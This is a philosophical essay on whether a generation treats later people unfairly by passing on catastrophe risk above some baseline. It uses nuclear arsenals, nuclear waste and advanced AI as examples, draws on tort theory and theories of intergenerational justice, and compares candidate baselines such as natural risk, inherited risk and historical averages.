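# AI catastrophe risk and the background risk each generation passes on

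## What it means to pass risk to later generations

Passed-on risk is the chance of catastrophe that one generation's acts create for later generations. Nuclear weapons are a familiar source. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook on armaments, estimates that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Many of the people who will live under those weapons in 2060 have not been born yet. They had no say in building the weapons, and nothing they do can endanger the people who built them.

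How much danger may a generation leave behind before later people have a fair complaint against it? This question now applies to advanced AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) expects AI to be a significant source of danger once it far surpasses human intelligence.

One answer takes the form of a rule:

*A generation that exposes later people to a chance of catastrophe treats them unfairly only if the risk it passes on exceeds a baseline.*

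Later people have no complaint of unfairness if the risk passed on to them is at or below the baseline. Under the "only if" rule, exceeding the baseline is necessary for unfairness but not sufficient, because a generation that exceeded it to escape something worse might still have a defence. The rule covers only unfairness, so passing on a risk below the baseline can still be reckless or stupid.

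Similar ideas appear in writing about risks between people who live at the same time. The legal scholar George Fletcher tied liability to risks greater than those people ordinarily impose on one another, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts exposing someone to a risk when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Applying the rule to generations requires a baseline, and there are several candidates. Rohlfing (2023), in *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, reports that the political scientist Joseph Nye starts from a duty to leave future generations roughly equal chances of survival. Ekeli, in *Environmental Risks*, rules out risks that threaten later people's ability to meet their physiological needs, provided that scientifically based scenarios support the assessment. Unlike Nye's standard, Ekeli's sets a minimum that doesn't depend on how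 other generations fared.

### Why later people cannot consent or return the risk

Two drivers on the same road face reciprocal risk, because they endanger each other to about the same degree and both get to use the road. A risk is nonreciprocal when one party imposes it without facing a comparable risk in return. Risk to the distant future is always nonreciprocal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* gives the reasons: people whose lives don't overlap neither cooperate nor exchange anything, and the living hold permanent power over those who come later. Someone born in 2400 can never gain power over people alive today, as a contemporary might.

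The point is weaker for neighbouring generations, since children can grow up to neglect their parents or tax their pensions. Some philosophers, including Axel Gosseries, also defend indirect reciprocity, in which the first person to contribute need not be among those who eventually benefit. For example, a generation might repay its predecessors by providing for its successors. Indirect reciprocity may justify a duty to later generations, but it still doesn't expose those who create a danger to any risk from the people who must live with it.

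Consent can't justify passing risk to later generations, because nobody can ask people who don't exist yet. One could instead try to guess what they would have agreed to. *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall, 2011) considers an argument of this sort. A policy as large as nuclear deterrence changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so within a few generations nearly everyone alive owes their existence to it. This raises what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how a policy can have harmed people who would never have lived without it. The argument is that such people might "waive" any rights against the policy.

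Rendall answers with a case from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A couple agrees to have a child and sell him into slavery. His life will be hard but worth living, and he might accept the bargain if anyone could ask him beforehand. The couple still exploits him, because they use their control over his existence to impose unfair terms on him. If that is right, a guess at what later people would accept doesn't show that they received a fair share, and the baseline needs another justification.

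A broader objection is that only someone who can exercise a right can have one, so people in the distant future would have no rights against the living. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, gives the example of a terrorist who sets a time bomb that kills a dozen children eighty years later, after his own death. The children did not exist when he set the bomb, but it is hard to believe that he violated nobody's rights.

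### Running, inheriting and passing on a risk

A generation runs a risk when a catastrophe could happen during its lifetime. It inherits a risk when earlier generations created it. It passes on a risk when its own actions create a chance of catastrophe for later generations, no matter when the catastrophe would happen.

People who came of age in 1990 inherited the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War. They have lived with the risk of nuclear war ever since, and they pass risk on to the extent that they maintain the weapons. Under the rule, only the risk they pass on counts against them. Treating all the danger a generation lived through as risk it passed on blames it for its parents' acts.

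A generation that builds nuclear weapons can run a risk and pass it on at the same time, because a war in its own lifetime could also ruin the land for its descendants. Rendall (2011) imagines a country that builds nuclear weapons and has eight generations of peace before a war kills two-thirds of the population. The people alive at the time of the war have shared in the gains of peace, and on Rendall's account they may have no complaint beyond bad luck. Everyone born afterwards inherits a polluted world without having benefited from the peace. In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, Rendall (2022) calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because the benefits come at once, while much of the expected harm falls on the distant future.

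It is harder to say how much of the nuclear danger in 2100 is the responsibility of the people who built the first warheads. Stärk (2025), in *False Twins*, points out that the nuclear risk from a past choice disappears if the world avoids catastrophe, whereas climate risks accumulate and intensify. But if each generation keeps its arsenal, the probability that some generation will face the aftermath of a nuclear war keeps growing. One reasonable way to divide the blame between the builders and the successors who chose to keep the arsenals is to hold the builders responsible for whatever danger later people could not remove without unacceptable harm, and the successors for the rest. The builders' share may be large. Rendall (2007) argues that nuclear states cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm during a conflict, and that a failed attempt at disarmament could make catastrophic war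 more likely.

### Lasting hazards and disasters that leave no successors

Arsenals, radioactive waste and dangerous knowledge are lasting hazards that leave later generations at risk. Some are easier to undo than others. A government can dismantle a warhead, but it cannot erase the knowledge of how to build one. Waste stays dangerous even if nobody does anything further. The legal scholar Gregory Scott Crespi imagines a policy of dumping high-level waste in the Pacific in steel barrels that would last perhaps 200 years in salt water. The policy would free billions of dollars a year for the people who adopted it, and the barrels would start to leak long after those people had died.

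With all these hazards, somebody will be alive later to suffer the harm and complain of it, but a disaster that killed everyone next year would leave no such person. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, an act can be wrong only if it harms somebody who exists or will exist, and preventing a person's existence does not harm that person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). So generations that are never born have no complaint of unfairness. This is a problem for a rule based on later people's complaints, because the rule seems to leave out most of what extinction would destroy.

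Whether a disaster that kills everyone is unfair to later generations depends partly on when it happens. Suppose an act today causes such a disaster sixty years from now. Most of the victims will have been born after the act, and they have the same complaint as the children killed by the time bomb. If the disaster comes next year instead, the victims are people already living, including children who had no part in the decision, and any unfairness is between contemporaries.

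The rest of the loss needs a different objection, based on how much would be lost. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total extinction ends all later history. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* calculates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10^16 lives of normal length. Someone moved by that number could condemn even a very small risk of extinction while agreeing that it treats nobody unfairly.

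### Kinds of catastrophe and kinds of risk

Writers on catastrophe use several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- Extinction risk is the probability that no humans remain.
- An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would qualify even with millions of survivors.
- A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Studies set the threshold at different death tolls, so a figure means little without its threshold.

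Even the standard definitions of existential catastrophe vary. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) refers to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Bostrom's definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include successors who are not biologically human. If machines replaced people and went on to build something valuable, humans would be extinct, but Bostrom's definition might not count this as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves also discusses whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value.

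The timing of a risk matters as well as its outcome. Bostrom distinguishes state risk from step risk, and McAleese applies the distinction to AI. State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition, such as living with the threat of asteroids or a standing nuclear arsenal. Step risk arises once, during a transition. McAleese treats the arrival of superintelligent AI as a step risk because the danger rises sharply when the system appears and then stops accumulating, either because the catastrophe has happened or because a well-behaved system can prevent other catastrophes. This assumes that one of those two outcomes follows. If dangerous AI systems instead stayed in use for decades, with a chance of disaster each year, they would be a state risk like nuclear arsenals.

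### From an annual hazard to a longer period

State risks usually come as an annual hazard, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Call it *h*. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *h*. The chance of getting through *n* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *h*)^*n*. Whatever is left over is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period:

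Risk over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Take a hazard of 0.01% a year, so that *h* is 0.0001. Over a 25-year generation the risk is 1 − 0.9999^25, or about 0.25%. Over a century it is about 1%. For hazards this small, multiplying the annual figure by the number of years gives nearly the same answer. The shortcut fails for larger ones:

| Annual hazard | Over 25 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
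|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.25% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | over 99.9% |

Rendall's 2007 article treats 1% a year as a plausible guess for the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. At that rate, the cumulative risk passes 50% after 69 years. Any constant annual risk above zero makes the disaster almost certain if it continues long enough.

However, the formula assumes that the hazard stays constant. The physicist Richard Garwin worked out a case in which it falls. If the hazard starts at 1% a year and falls by 20% every year, the annual figures (1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on) add up to 5%, and the risk for all time is slightly less than that. Rendall thinks such steady progress is optimistic. Still, both cases start from the same annual hazard, and the risk a generation passes on depends heavily on whether it leaves that hazard constant or starts it falling.

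### Why the figures do not compare directly

A 1% annual chance of nuclear war can't be compared directly with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century, because the two figures cover different periods and different outcomes. A 1% annual chance comes to about 63% over a century, but most nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the comparison also requires the chance that a nuclear war would become an existential catastrophe. If that chance were one in a hundred (a number chosen only for illustration), the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war would be 0.01% a year, or about 1% over a century.

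Estimates for AI alone are also hard to compare. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave, on average, an 18% chance that machines able to do most human jobs would cause an existential catastrophe. In another survey, the median estimate for an "extremely bad outcome" was 5%. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the 21st century at about 10%, allowing for likely efforts to prevent it. McAleese's own guess was 50% for a superintelligence created in 2022, when researchers had done little work on making one safe. The 18% assumes that the machines get built, while Ord's 10% must also allow for the chance that they don't arrive by 2100. Someone who thought they had an 80% chance of arriving by then would have to lower the 18% to about 14% before comparing it with Ord's estimate.

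Step risks can't be meaningfully converted to an annual rate. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is roughly 0.1% a year, or 2.6% for each 25-year generation. But if the transition happens within a single generation, the people alive then face almost the whole 10%, so a baseline expressed as risk per generation should use the full figure.

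## The argument that only an unusually large risk is unfair

The case for a baseline starts in tort law, which covers when people must pay for injuring others. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) distinguished the risks people must accept as part of living together from the risks that give them a claim against somebody. He concluded that victims have a right to compensation when their injury comes from a risk "greater in degree and different in order" from those they impose on the person who injured them. If the two sides endanger each other to roughly the same degree, whoever is injured bears the loss.

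### Shared risks between neighbours

Two aircraft in the same airspace can each bring the other down. After a collision, one owner has a claim against the other only if someone flew or maintained a plane negligently. But a homeowner does nothing to endanger the aircraft passing overhead. If an aircraft falls on the house, the aircraft's owner has to pay even if nobody was careless.

Fletcher explains the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher*, from the 1860s, in the same way (the shared name is a coincidence). A landowner built a reservoir near a coal mine, and the water broke into an abandoned shaft under his land and flooded his neighbour's mine. The courts made the landowner pay, although the reservoir was legal and he wasn't legally responsible for the carelessness of the engineers, who were independent contractors. Fletcher thinks the mine owner won because a reservoir was a danger that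 miners did not create for one another. He thinks the mine owner would have lost in textile country, where mills, dams and reservoirs were common.

The size of a shared risk doesn't matter on this account. Motorists expose one another to grave risks and ballplayers to slight ones, and neither group can complain about the ordinary dangers of the activity. Each person can demand only roughly the same security as everyone else. The usefulness of the activity doesn't matter either. Fletcher contrasts his view with a cost-benefit test, under which victims get nothing if the risk did more good than harm overall. If his view carries over to generations, a government could not answer a complaint about its nuclear weapons by showing that the world gained from them overall.

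Fletcher leaves open how to treat risks that people impose on each other at different times. Suppose a motorist hits a pedestrian who is walking to his own parked car. The pedestrian endangers nobody at that moment, but he will a few minutes later, when he drives. Fletcher refers to the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who described a pool of risks in which dangers that occur at different times offset one another. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, connects Fried's account with the social contract and its ideals of equal freedom and mutual benefit. In a pool, the risks don't have to balance in every accident, as long as people add about as much risk over time as they live with.

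### Hansson's five rules

Fletcher's principle determines who pays after an accident. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, asks when anyone may expose another person to a risk at all. He presumes that people have a right not to be endangered by others, and he tries five rules in turn for what could override that right.

The simplest rule is to allow a risk whenever a greater benefit outweighs it, no matter who gets the benefit. Hansson rejects this rule because it permits endangering one person for another's gain. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose neighbours bear all the health risk but receive only a small part of the economic benefit. In another of his cases, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90% chance of dying. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending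 the repairman minimises expected deaths, at 0.9 against 10, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because sending him would be unfair to him.

Requiring the benefit to go to the person who bears the risk would be far too strict. Hansson and other drivers in Stockholm don't benefit from each other's driving, so under that rule each could forbid the others to drive, and almost all technology would have to stop.

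The third rule also allows a risk that several people share, provided that the whole arrangement benefits each of them. Drivers can then accept one another's driving. But it only lets people trade a risk for the same risk. Hansson gives the example of a factory that makes a product you don't use and emits a chemical that slightly endangers you. A distant factory makes something you do use and endangers a person who buys the first factory's product. You and that person are exchanging risks and benefits, but the rule doesn't allow the exchange because the two risks are different.

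The fourth rule covers such exchanges by requiring a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. But a system could meet this requirement even if a lower class did all the dangerous work while an upper class was protected, as long as the lower class was marginally better off than it would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds a requirement of justice, proposing that the system must be equitable as well as advantageous to the person at risk. He calls this rule preliminary and leaves "equitable" unspecified.

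### The extension to generations

Neither of these works was about later generations, and Fletcher's principle does not produce a baseline for them if one applies it directly. Since risk to the distant future is always nonreciprocal, any harm that followed would support a claim, however small the risk had been. Someone who wants a baseline above zero has to find something in the relation between generations that plays the part of shared risk. The argument can go like this:

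1. People have no complaint of unfairness about risks that the members of a community impose on one another in roughly equal measure.
2. Risks can count as equal in this sense even if they occur at different times and fall on different people.
3. Every generation inherits some risk from earlier generations and passes some on to later ones.
4. A generation that passes on a normal level of risk is therefore in the same position as an ordinary driver among other drivers. The normal level is the counterpart of shared risk.
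5. So later people have a complaint of unfairness only if the risk passed on to them exceeds the normal level.

"Normal" could mean the amount of risk a generation inherited, the historical average, or something else. The argument has the same structure in each case.

The principle of indirect reciprocity, which Axel Gosseries defends, gives the fourth premise some support. In one version, each generation owes the next at least as much as it received from the one before. By analogy, a generation could pass on as much danger as it inherited and still meet its obligation.

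The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Few people would deny the first, that drivers must accept the risk of ordinary driving. The second is plausible for people who share a town and take turns endangering one another, and the third only describes history. The fourth applies a principle about people who endanger one another to risks that earlier generations impose on later ones, which cannot impose risks in return.

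### Whether a chain can replace an exchange

Fletcher bases the no-claim result on what he calls waiver. People who take up a risky activity give up some of the security they could otherwise have demanded from others who do the same. Someone born in 2150 has waived no claim against the people of 2026 who endangered her, even if she endangers people born in 2200.

A defender can answer that the pedestrian had not endangered the motorist at the time either, yet Fried's pool still counts the pedestrian's own driving against him. But the pedestrian and the motorist belong to the same pool. Both get to use the roads, and next week the pedestrian may drive past the motorist's children. Two generations a century apart cannot exchange risks in this way.

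The defender might then argue from equality instead of exchange. If every generation inherits about as much danger as it passes on, they all end up in the same position. This argument has some force. But Gosseries's rule is about what a generation gives, and it's much easier to see how receiving a benefit creates a debt to third parties than how suffering a harm creates a permission to harm others. People whose parents paid for their education may owe their own children an education, but people whose parents neglected them don't gain a right to neglect their own children.

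Equal shares of risk can also add up to a likely catastrophe over a long enough period. If forty generations in a row each inherit a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe and leave it unchanged, the chance of a catastrophe over those thousand years is about 63%, even though no generation raised the risk. It is unclear whether this is unfair to anyone.

Whether this argument works depends on whether the catastrophe leaves survivors. Under a constant risk of extinction, everyone who is ever born faces the same danger while alive, so in one sense they are all equally secure. The growing loss consists mostly of people who never exist, and they have no complaint of unfairness. But if the catastrophe leaves survivors in lasting ruin, someone born a thousand years from now would have a 63% chance of being born into a ruined world, compared with about 0.1% for someone born next year. The later person is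 far less secure, even though each generation has followed the same rule.

### Whether common practice makes a risk fair

Suppose each intake of recruits in a barracks beats the next, so that over a career every recruit takes and gives an equal share. The newest recruit still has a complaint, and nobody would answer it by saying the beating was no worse than usual. The chain in the argument has the same structure, so receiving a harm and passing it on can't be enough to make it fair.

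Fletcher's own account has the same problem on a smaller scale. He allows that negligent driving might be reciprocal among people who all drive negligently. Hurd (2003) criticises this view in *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, using the example of speeding on Californian freeways. So many people speed there that the risks are symmetrical, so on Fletcher's view a speeder would not count as negligent even if the speeding did more harm than good. That may be tolerable between two speeders, but not for a child walking beside the road. Later people are more like the child, because they face the danger without having joined in the practice.

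The defender can reply that beatings are pointless, while most of the risk that generations pass on is a side effect of farming, industry and defence. This is a good reply to the barracks case, but it justifies the risk by the benefits of the activity that creates it. How common the risk is then matters only as weak evidence that the activity is worthwhile.

### What later people receive in return

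Once benefits count, the size of a risk alone can't determine whether it is fair. Under Hansson's final rule, a small risk can be unfair if the people who bear it get nothing in return, and a fairly large one can be acceptable if it is part of an arrangement that gives them a fair share of the advantages. Crespi's barrels of nuclear waste would clearly violate this rule, since the people exposed to the leaks get none of the savings. A rule based only on the total risk passed on might permit the barrels, because one leaking dump adds little to the total.

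Hansson's approach also shifts the burden of proof. Under the baseline rule, later people have no complaint until someone shows that the risk they received was above normal. Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, so whoever creates the risk has to justify exposing these particular people to it.

A reasonable defense of the baseline is that Hansson's rule judges a whole system of risk-taking. The history that produced nuclear arsenals also produced vaccines and electric light, and a person born in 2100 inherits all of them. She may be better off with both the technology and the danger than with neither. If so, a normal level of passed-on risk would be part of a system that works to her advantage. The same might be true of AI if it brought later people large enough benefits.

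Hansson's two-class society shows the weakness of this response. The lower class was also slightly better off inside the system than outside it, but its share was still unfair. If a generation could have passed on the vaccines without the arsenals, the value of the vaccines doesn't excuse the arsenals. The response works best for dangers that can't be separated from something later people want, such as knowledge of chemistry that can be used to make both medicines and weapons.

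Keating's work on tort law gives a further reason to look at benefits. He defends enterprise liability, under which a business pays for the accidents typical of its activities even if it was not negligent. He notes that a test of reciprocal risk does little to support enterprise liability, which spreads the cost of accidents across the people who gain from the activity, such as manufacturers and their customers. When a generation passes on risk, the burden can fall on other people instead, because those who gained may be long dead before any harm occurs.

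Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, goes further and rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no compelling moral reason for it in fairness, standing or causation, and argues from cases that two other considerations override it: how far each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both usually count against the generation that creates a danger. Later people can't choose whether an earlier generation builds a reservoir or a warhead. If Slavny is right, the first premise is also in doubt, because ordinary driving would be fair mainly because drivers benefit from the roads and have some control over the danger, and later people lack both the benefit and the control.

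### Compensation when nobody is left

Another difficulty is that Fletcher meant his principle to decide who is owed compensation, not which risks people may take. In a Minnesota case decided in 1910, a captain kept his ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting out to sea would have been foolhardy. The ship did $500 worth of damage to the dock, and the ship's owner had to pay even though the captain had acted reasonably. Fletcher treats damages as a substitute for equal security. He thinks society may sometimes need to distribute risk unequally, and that a person who bears more than a fair share is then entitled to payment, but not necessarily to stop the activity.

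After an extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation. This is the extreme case of what Karhu, in *Non-Compensable Harms*, calls a non-compensable harm, which is one whose victims can't be fully compensated, for instance because they are dead.

One could conclude that Fletcher's principle doesn't apply to extinction. A stricter conclusion seems more faithful to his reasoning. He tolerates unequal risk because payment can make up for it, so the objection to unequal risk should be stronger where payment is impossible. On either reading, the principle gives no reason to think that a normal level of extinction risk is fair.

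Payment in advance might be an exception. Hurd argues that if the wrong lies in taking more than one's share of risk, as Fletcher seems to think, then people should pay for the risk itself, whether or not an accident happens. She means this as a criticism, because it would turn tort law into a system of taxes on dangerous activities. Dog owners, snowmobile drivers and people with unlit staircases would pay into a fund, and somebody would have to add up every danger each neighbour creates for the others, which she regards as unworkable. The idea is more attractive between generations. Those alive now can't compensate anyone after an extinction, but they could leave something of value to the people who will live under the threat. Defenders of the baseline would then need to show that the generation had left it.

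### Extinction as a different kind of risk

The words "different in order" also count against a rule based only on the size of a risk. A careless driver creates more of an ordinary risk, while the owner of the Rylands reservoir created a kind of risk that his neighbours didn't impose on him. Fletcher counts both risks as nonreciprocal, so in practice a difference in either amount or kind seems to be enough. A risk of extinction might then be unfair because it is of a new kind, even if the total danger passed on stayed within the usual range.

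One principled reason to treat extinction differently from other shared risks is that its losses can't even out. Shared risks are tolerable partly because losses usually do. Hurd explains that people who impose equal risks on one another can expect, over time, to cause harm about as often as they suffer it, so paying each other compensation would only add costs. Hansson describes the same effect for expected deaths. If compulsory seat belts would cut a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, then about 100 fewer people a year will actually die, because random effects cancel out over many accidents. They don't cancel out in a single choice between a 0.1% chance of killing fifty people and a 10% chance of killing one. He adds that an event like nuclear war could never even out, even if we pooled all human decisions. Extinction is the clearest example, since it leaves no later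 period in which the losses could balance.

But sorting risks into kinds is hard, as Fletcher admits. One neighbour's dog presumably offsets another's cat, but it is less clear whether a car offsets a bicycle, or whether playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods. He says that deciding takes judgment and a feel for similarities. Hurd thinks this difficulty defeats his argument. In one of her examples, a man keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that pounces from high places, and his neighbour likes to hang heavy safes over the pavement. The two risks offset each other if both are described as "risks from above", but under a finer description no risk offsets any other.

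How risks are grouped largely determines the baseline. Someone who groups nuclear war, soil erosion and advanced AI together as "danger to later people" can fit a new technology into the usual total fairly easily. If AI is a separate category, it has no earlier level for comparison, and any risk from it is above normal. A middle course would be to group risks by outcome, counting every human-made cause of extinction towards one total and a famine with survivors towards another. This fits the evening-out argument, which depends on how a disaster ends rather than what causes it.

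### Whether a risk can wrong people who do not yet exist

Hurd has a more basic objection, which would rule out all complaints about risk. If the laws of physics fix what will happen, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch had an objective probability of zero of hitting it. A risk is therefore an estimate made from limited evidence, and it is unclear whose evidence should count, since the person who fired the gun and the person who walked past knew different things. Hurd also asks what is bad about a risk that comes to nothing. If someone walks under a hanging safe, never learns of it and goes home unharmed, his life is no worse than if the safe had not been there. She concludes that he has suffered no wrong, although whoever hung the safe may well deserve blame.

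Applied to generations, this means that today's acts wrong people in 2150 only if the disaster happens. That would be an awkward guide for decisions now, since nobody could find out whether a policy was unfair until its effects were over. Her question about evidence has a workable answer, though. A generation should be judged by the evidence it had or could reasonably have obtained, because it had nothing else to act on.

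The philosopher Rahul Kumar also thinks that risk is a matter of evidence, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He discusses a case of Parfit's in which a community buries nuclear waste where there will be no earthquakes for at least three centuries, in order to live somewhat better over the next hundred years. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of forty. Their lives were worth living, and they would not have existed under the safer policy. It seems to follow that the policy put none of them at risk.

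Kumar's answer draws on the moral theory of T. M. Scanlon, in which people wrong one another by breaking principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. His argument has four steps:

- People assess a principle before they know how things will turn out, so a possible disaster counts against it in proportion to its likelihood.
- They assess it from general standpoints, such as that of a driver or a pedestrian, because nobody can know every affected individual in advance.
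- A risk belongs to a general description in any case. A motorist's chance of dying on a certain road comes from figures for people who drive on it, and it doesn't depend on who he is.
- "People who will live in the further future" is a description of the same sort. Whoever turns out to fit it can object that the policy exposed people in their position to danger for a small gain.

On this view, the community wrongs later people even if the earthquake never comes. Kumar compares the community to a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Even if nothing happens, the driver has still wronged the parent and child. Kumar grants that the victims of the radiation can't wholly regret a decision they owe their lives to, but they can still blame the people who made it for caring so little about those who would come later.

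The disagreement with Hurd is partly about words, since she agrees that reckless people can be blameworthy without causing harm. Kumar's account is more useful for passed-on risk because it gives a generation something to check before acting. It also shows how later people can have a complaint despite the non-identity problem, without requiring a guess about what they would have accepted.

Kumar's argument doesn't support using inherited risk as a baseline, however. It weighs the reasons some people have for doing something risky against the reasons others have for wanting protection from it. That comparison depends on how likely the disaster is and how much the first group stands to gain, but not on how much danger earlier generations passed on. If Parfit's community had inherited an equally dangerous dump from its own ancestors, burying more waste for a slightly higher standard of living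 would still be wrong.

### Inherited danger as an excuse

A weaker version of the fourth premise is easier to defend. Fletcher distinguishes between justifying an act, which means the victim has no claim, and excusing it, which leaves the victim's right intact and only makes it unfair to hold this particular person responsible. His example is a New York cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman on the running board. The runaway cab seriously endangered nearby pedestrians, but the driver was under so much pressure that nobody could fairly demand that he stay at the wheel. People who created the emergency themselves can't use this excuse.

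Suppose a generation inherits nuclear arsenals and can't dismantle them without making war more likely, as Rendall feared might happen. Its position is much like the cab driver's. People born later can still object to the danger, but it would be hard to blame a generation that did what it could. That it passed on no more danger than it inherited is a fairly good excuse, though it would be a poor one if the generation could have reduced the danger with little sacrifice and didn't.

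The excuse also covers only the danger a generation inherited. People alive today did not inherit the risk from AI systems more capable than people the way they inherited warheads, because no earlier generation built such systems. A single company might say that competition leaves it no choice, but the generation as a whole can't say that, because it includes all the companies and the governments that could restrain them.

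## Ways to set the baseline

Anyone who accepts the baseline rule still has to say how much passed-on risk is normal. An invented generation makes it easier to compare six possible answers. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes expose it to a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe per century. Weapons and other dangers it inherited from its predecessors add 2% per century. It then builds a new technology that adds another 3%. If it leaves the old dangers in place, it passes on 2% per century without the technology and about 5% with it. (Independent risks of 2% and 3% combine to 4.94%, so simple addition is close enough.)

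### Natural risk alone

Future generations will face some risk from asteroids and volcanoes whatever anyone builds today. A human-made risk no larger than this natural one would hardly change their prospects, so one could argue that they have no grounds to complain about it.

The debate over nuclear waste produced a stricter version of this baseline. Cochran and Bodde (1983), in *Conflicting Views on a Neutrality Criterion for Radioactive Waste Management*, agree that a policy is acceptable if later people face no more risk than they would have faced without the waste. Cochran thinks each generation should try to leave the earth as it found it, so he would compare buried waste with the original uranium ore. He admits that perfect neutrality may be impossible, but he considers getting as close as possible the least unfair option. Neutrality would not allow the hypothetical generation to add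 any risk, whereas a baseline equal to natural risk would allow it to add 0.1%, doubling the total.

The extra 0.1% seems hard to justify. Lightning burns down some houses every year, but that doesn't entitle people to burn down the same number. The baseline can also move in an odd direction. If people halved the natural risk by learning to deflect asteroids, they would also have to halve the risk they were allowed to add, even though later people would be safer than before.

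A defender could fix the allowance at the level of natural risk before any protection. The main difficulty would be the strictness of this baseline. The hypothetical generation exceeds it twenty times over just by keeping what its predecessors left, and a generation that couldn't safely disarm would be unable to comply.

### The risk this generation inherited

*Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page 1982) compares a generation to someone who borrows a friend's house for a month. The guest should restock the refrigerator and mow the lawn before leaving, but doesn't owe the friend flowers. Page argues that a generation does nothing to earn the resources and culture it inherits, so it has no right to run them down. If safety is part of that inheritance, a generation should pass on no more danger than it received.

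Other accounts of what people owe their successors reach similar conclusions. Barry's *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* argues that future generations aren't responsible for the physical conditions they inherit, so it is unjust to leave them worse conditions than the living enjoy. Richards's *Contractarian Theory, Intergenerational Justice, and Energy Policy* (1983) uses social-contract theory to defend the standard of equal opportunity that Barry and Page propose. John Rawls held that once a society has secure and just institutions, each generation should leave at least the equivalent of what it received, as Lukas Meyer explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

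On Page's view, a generation may reduce the danger it inherited but doesn't have to. Others disagree. Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, sorts the main theories by whether they forbid, allow or require a generation to add to or deplete what it received.

The inherited level of risk may be too high. Suppose Page's guest arrives to find the stove leaking gas. Putting everything back as it was would leave the leak for the friend. Page seems aware of this problem, because he objects to economic models that treat the probability of extinction as fixed. He points out that the next generation's chance of survival depends heavily on what people do now, and he regards an adequate guarantee of survival as a central question of justice.

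In Rawls's theory, the people choosing a savings principle must want all earlier generations to have followed it too. If every generation had passed on no more human-made risk than it inherited, there would never have been any. The generation in the example inherits 2% only because an earlier generation broke the rule. The inherited-risk baseline is therefore as strict as neutrality if it applies to every generation, but if it applies only from today, the risk earlier generations left counts as acceptable to pass on. Rawls treats earlier generations' failure to comply as a separate problem, so his principle doesn't settle how much of the 2% the present generation has to remove.

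### The average that past generations passed on

The risk that one generation inherits may be unrepresentative. Using it as the baseline would allow people born after a reckless generation to impose more risk than people born after a careful one. Averaging over many generations removes this luck. It also fits the comparison with shared risk, in which "normal" refers to a general practice rather than one person's conduct.

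A baseline set by averaging past risk depends on how far back the average goes. Suppose human-made risk was zero until the last century, when it jumped to 2%. The average is 0.2% over ten centuries and 0.02% over a hundred, so someone who wanted to permit a new technology would choose the shorter period, and an opponent would choose the longer one. The median is zero over both periods.

The low figures for early centuries also aren't evidence that people were careful. Even a medieval kingdom that was reckless by the standards of its time would have passed on almost no human-made risk of extinction, because nobody knew how to cause extinction.

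Meyer discusses a similar proposal for well-being, under which people harm their successors by leaving them much worse off than the average person alive today. He doubts that a plausible standard could rest on such comparisons alone, since they can make any level of well-being acceptable, however low, as long as everyone shares it. Similarly, if every past generation had passed on a 20% risk of catastrophe, a baseline set at the average would allow the next generation to do the same.

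### The least risk compatible with ordinary life

Bodde points out that no human activity is free of risk, however carefully designed. Ekeli starts from a duty not to impose avoidable harm or risk on others. Together these ideas suggest a baseline equal to the risk that remains after people have taken every precaution compatible with a normal life. Later generations could hardly complain about a danger that nobody could reasonably have avoided.

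Some theories of justice are based on whether people have enough, and they help to explain how much sacrifice is reasonable. Meyer and Roser (2009) defend this kind of standard between generations in *Enough for the Future*. Meyer adds in his encyclopedia article that later people can't reasonably demand a trivial improvement if providing it would push the living below a decent level of well-being.

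"Least" is still hard to define. Bodde gives the example of a barrier around a canister of radioactive waste. Thickening the barrier makes it safer, but each increase helps less than the last. The second law of thermodynamics sets a maximum for the efficiency of heat engines, but no physical law sets one for safety, so somebody can always argue for a thicker barrier.

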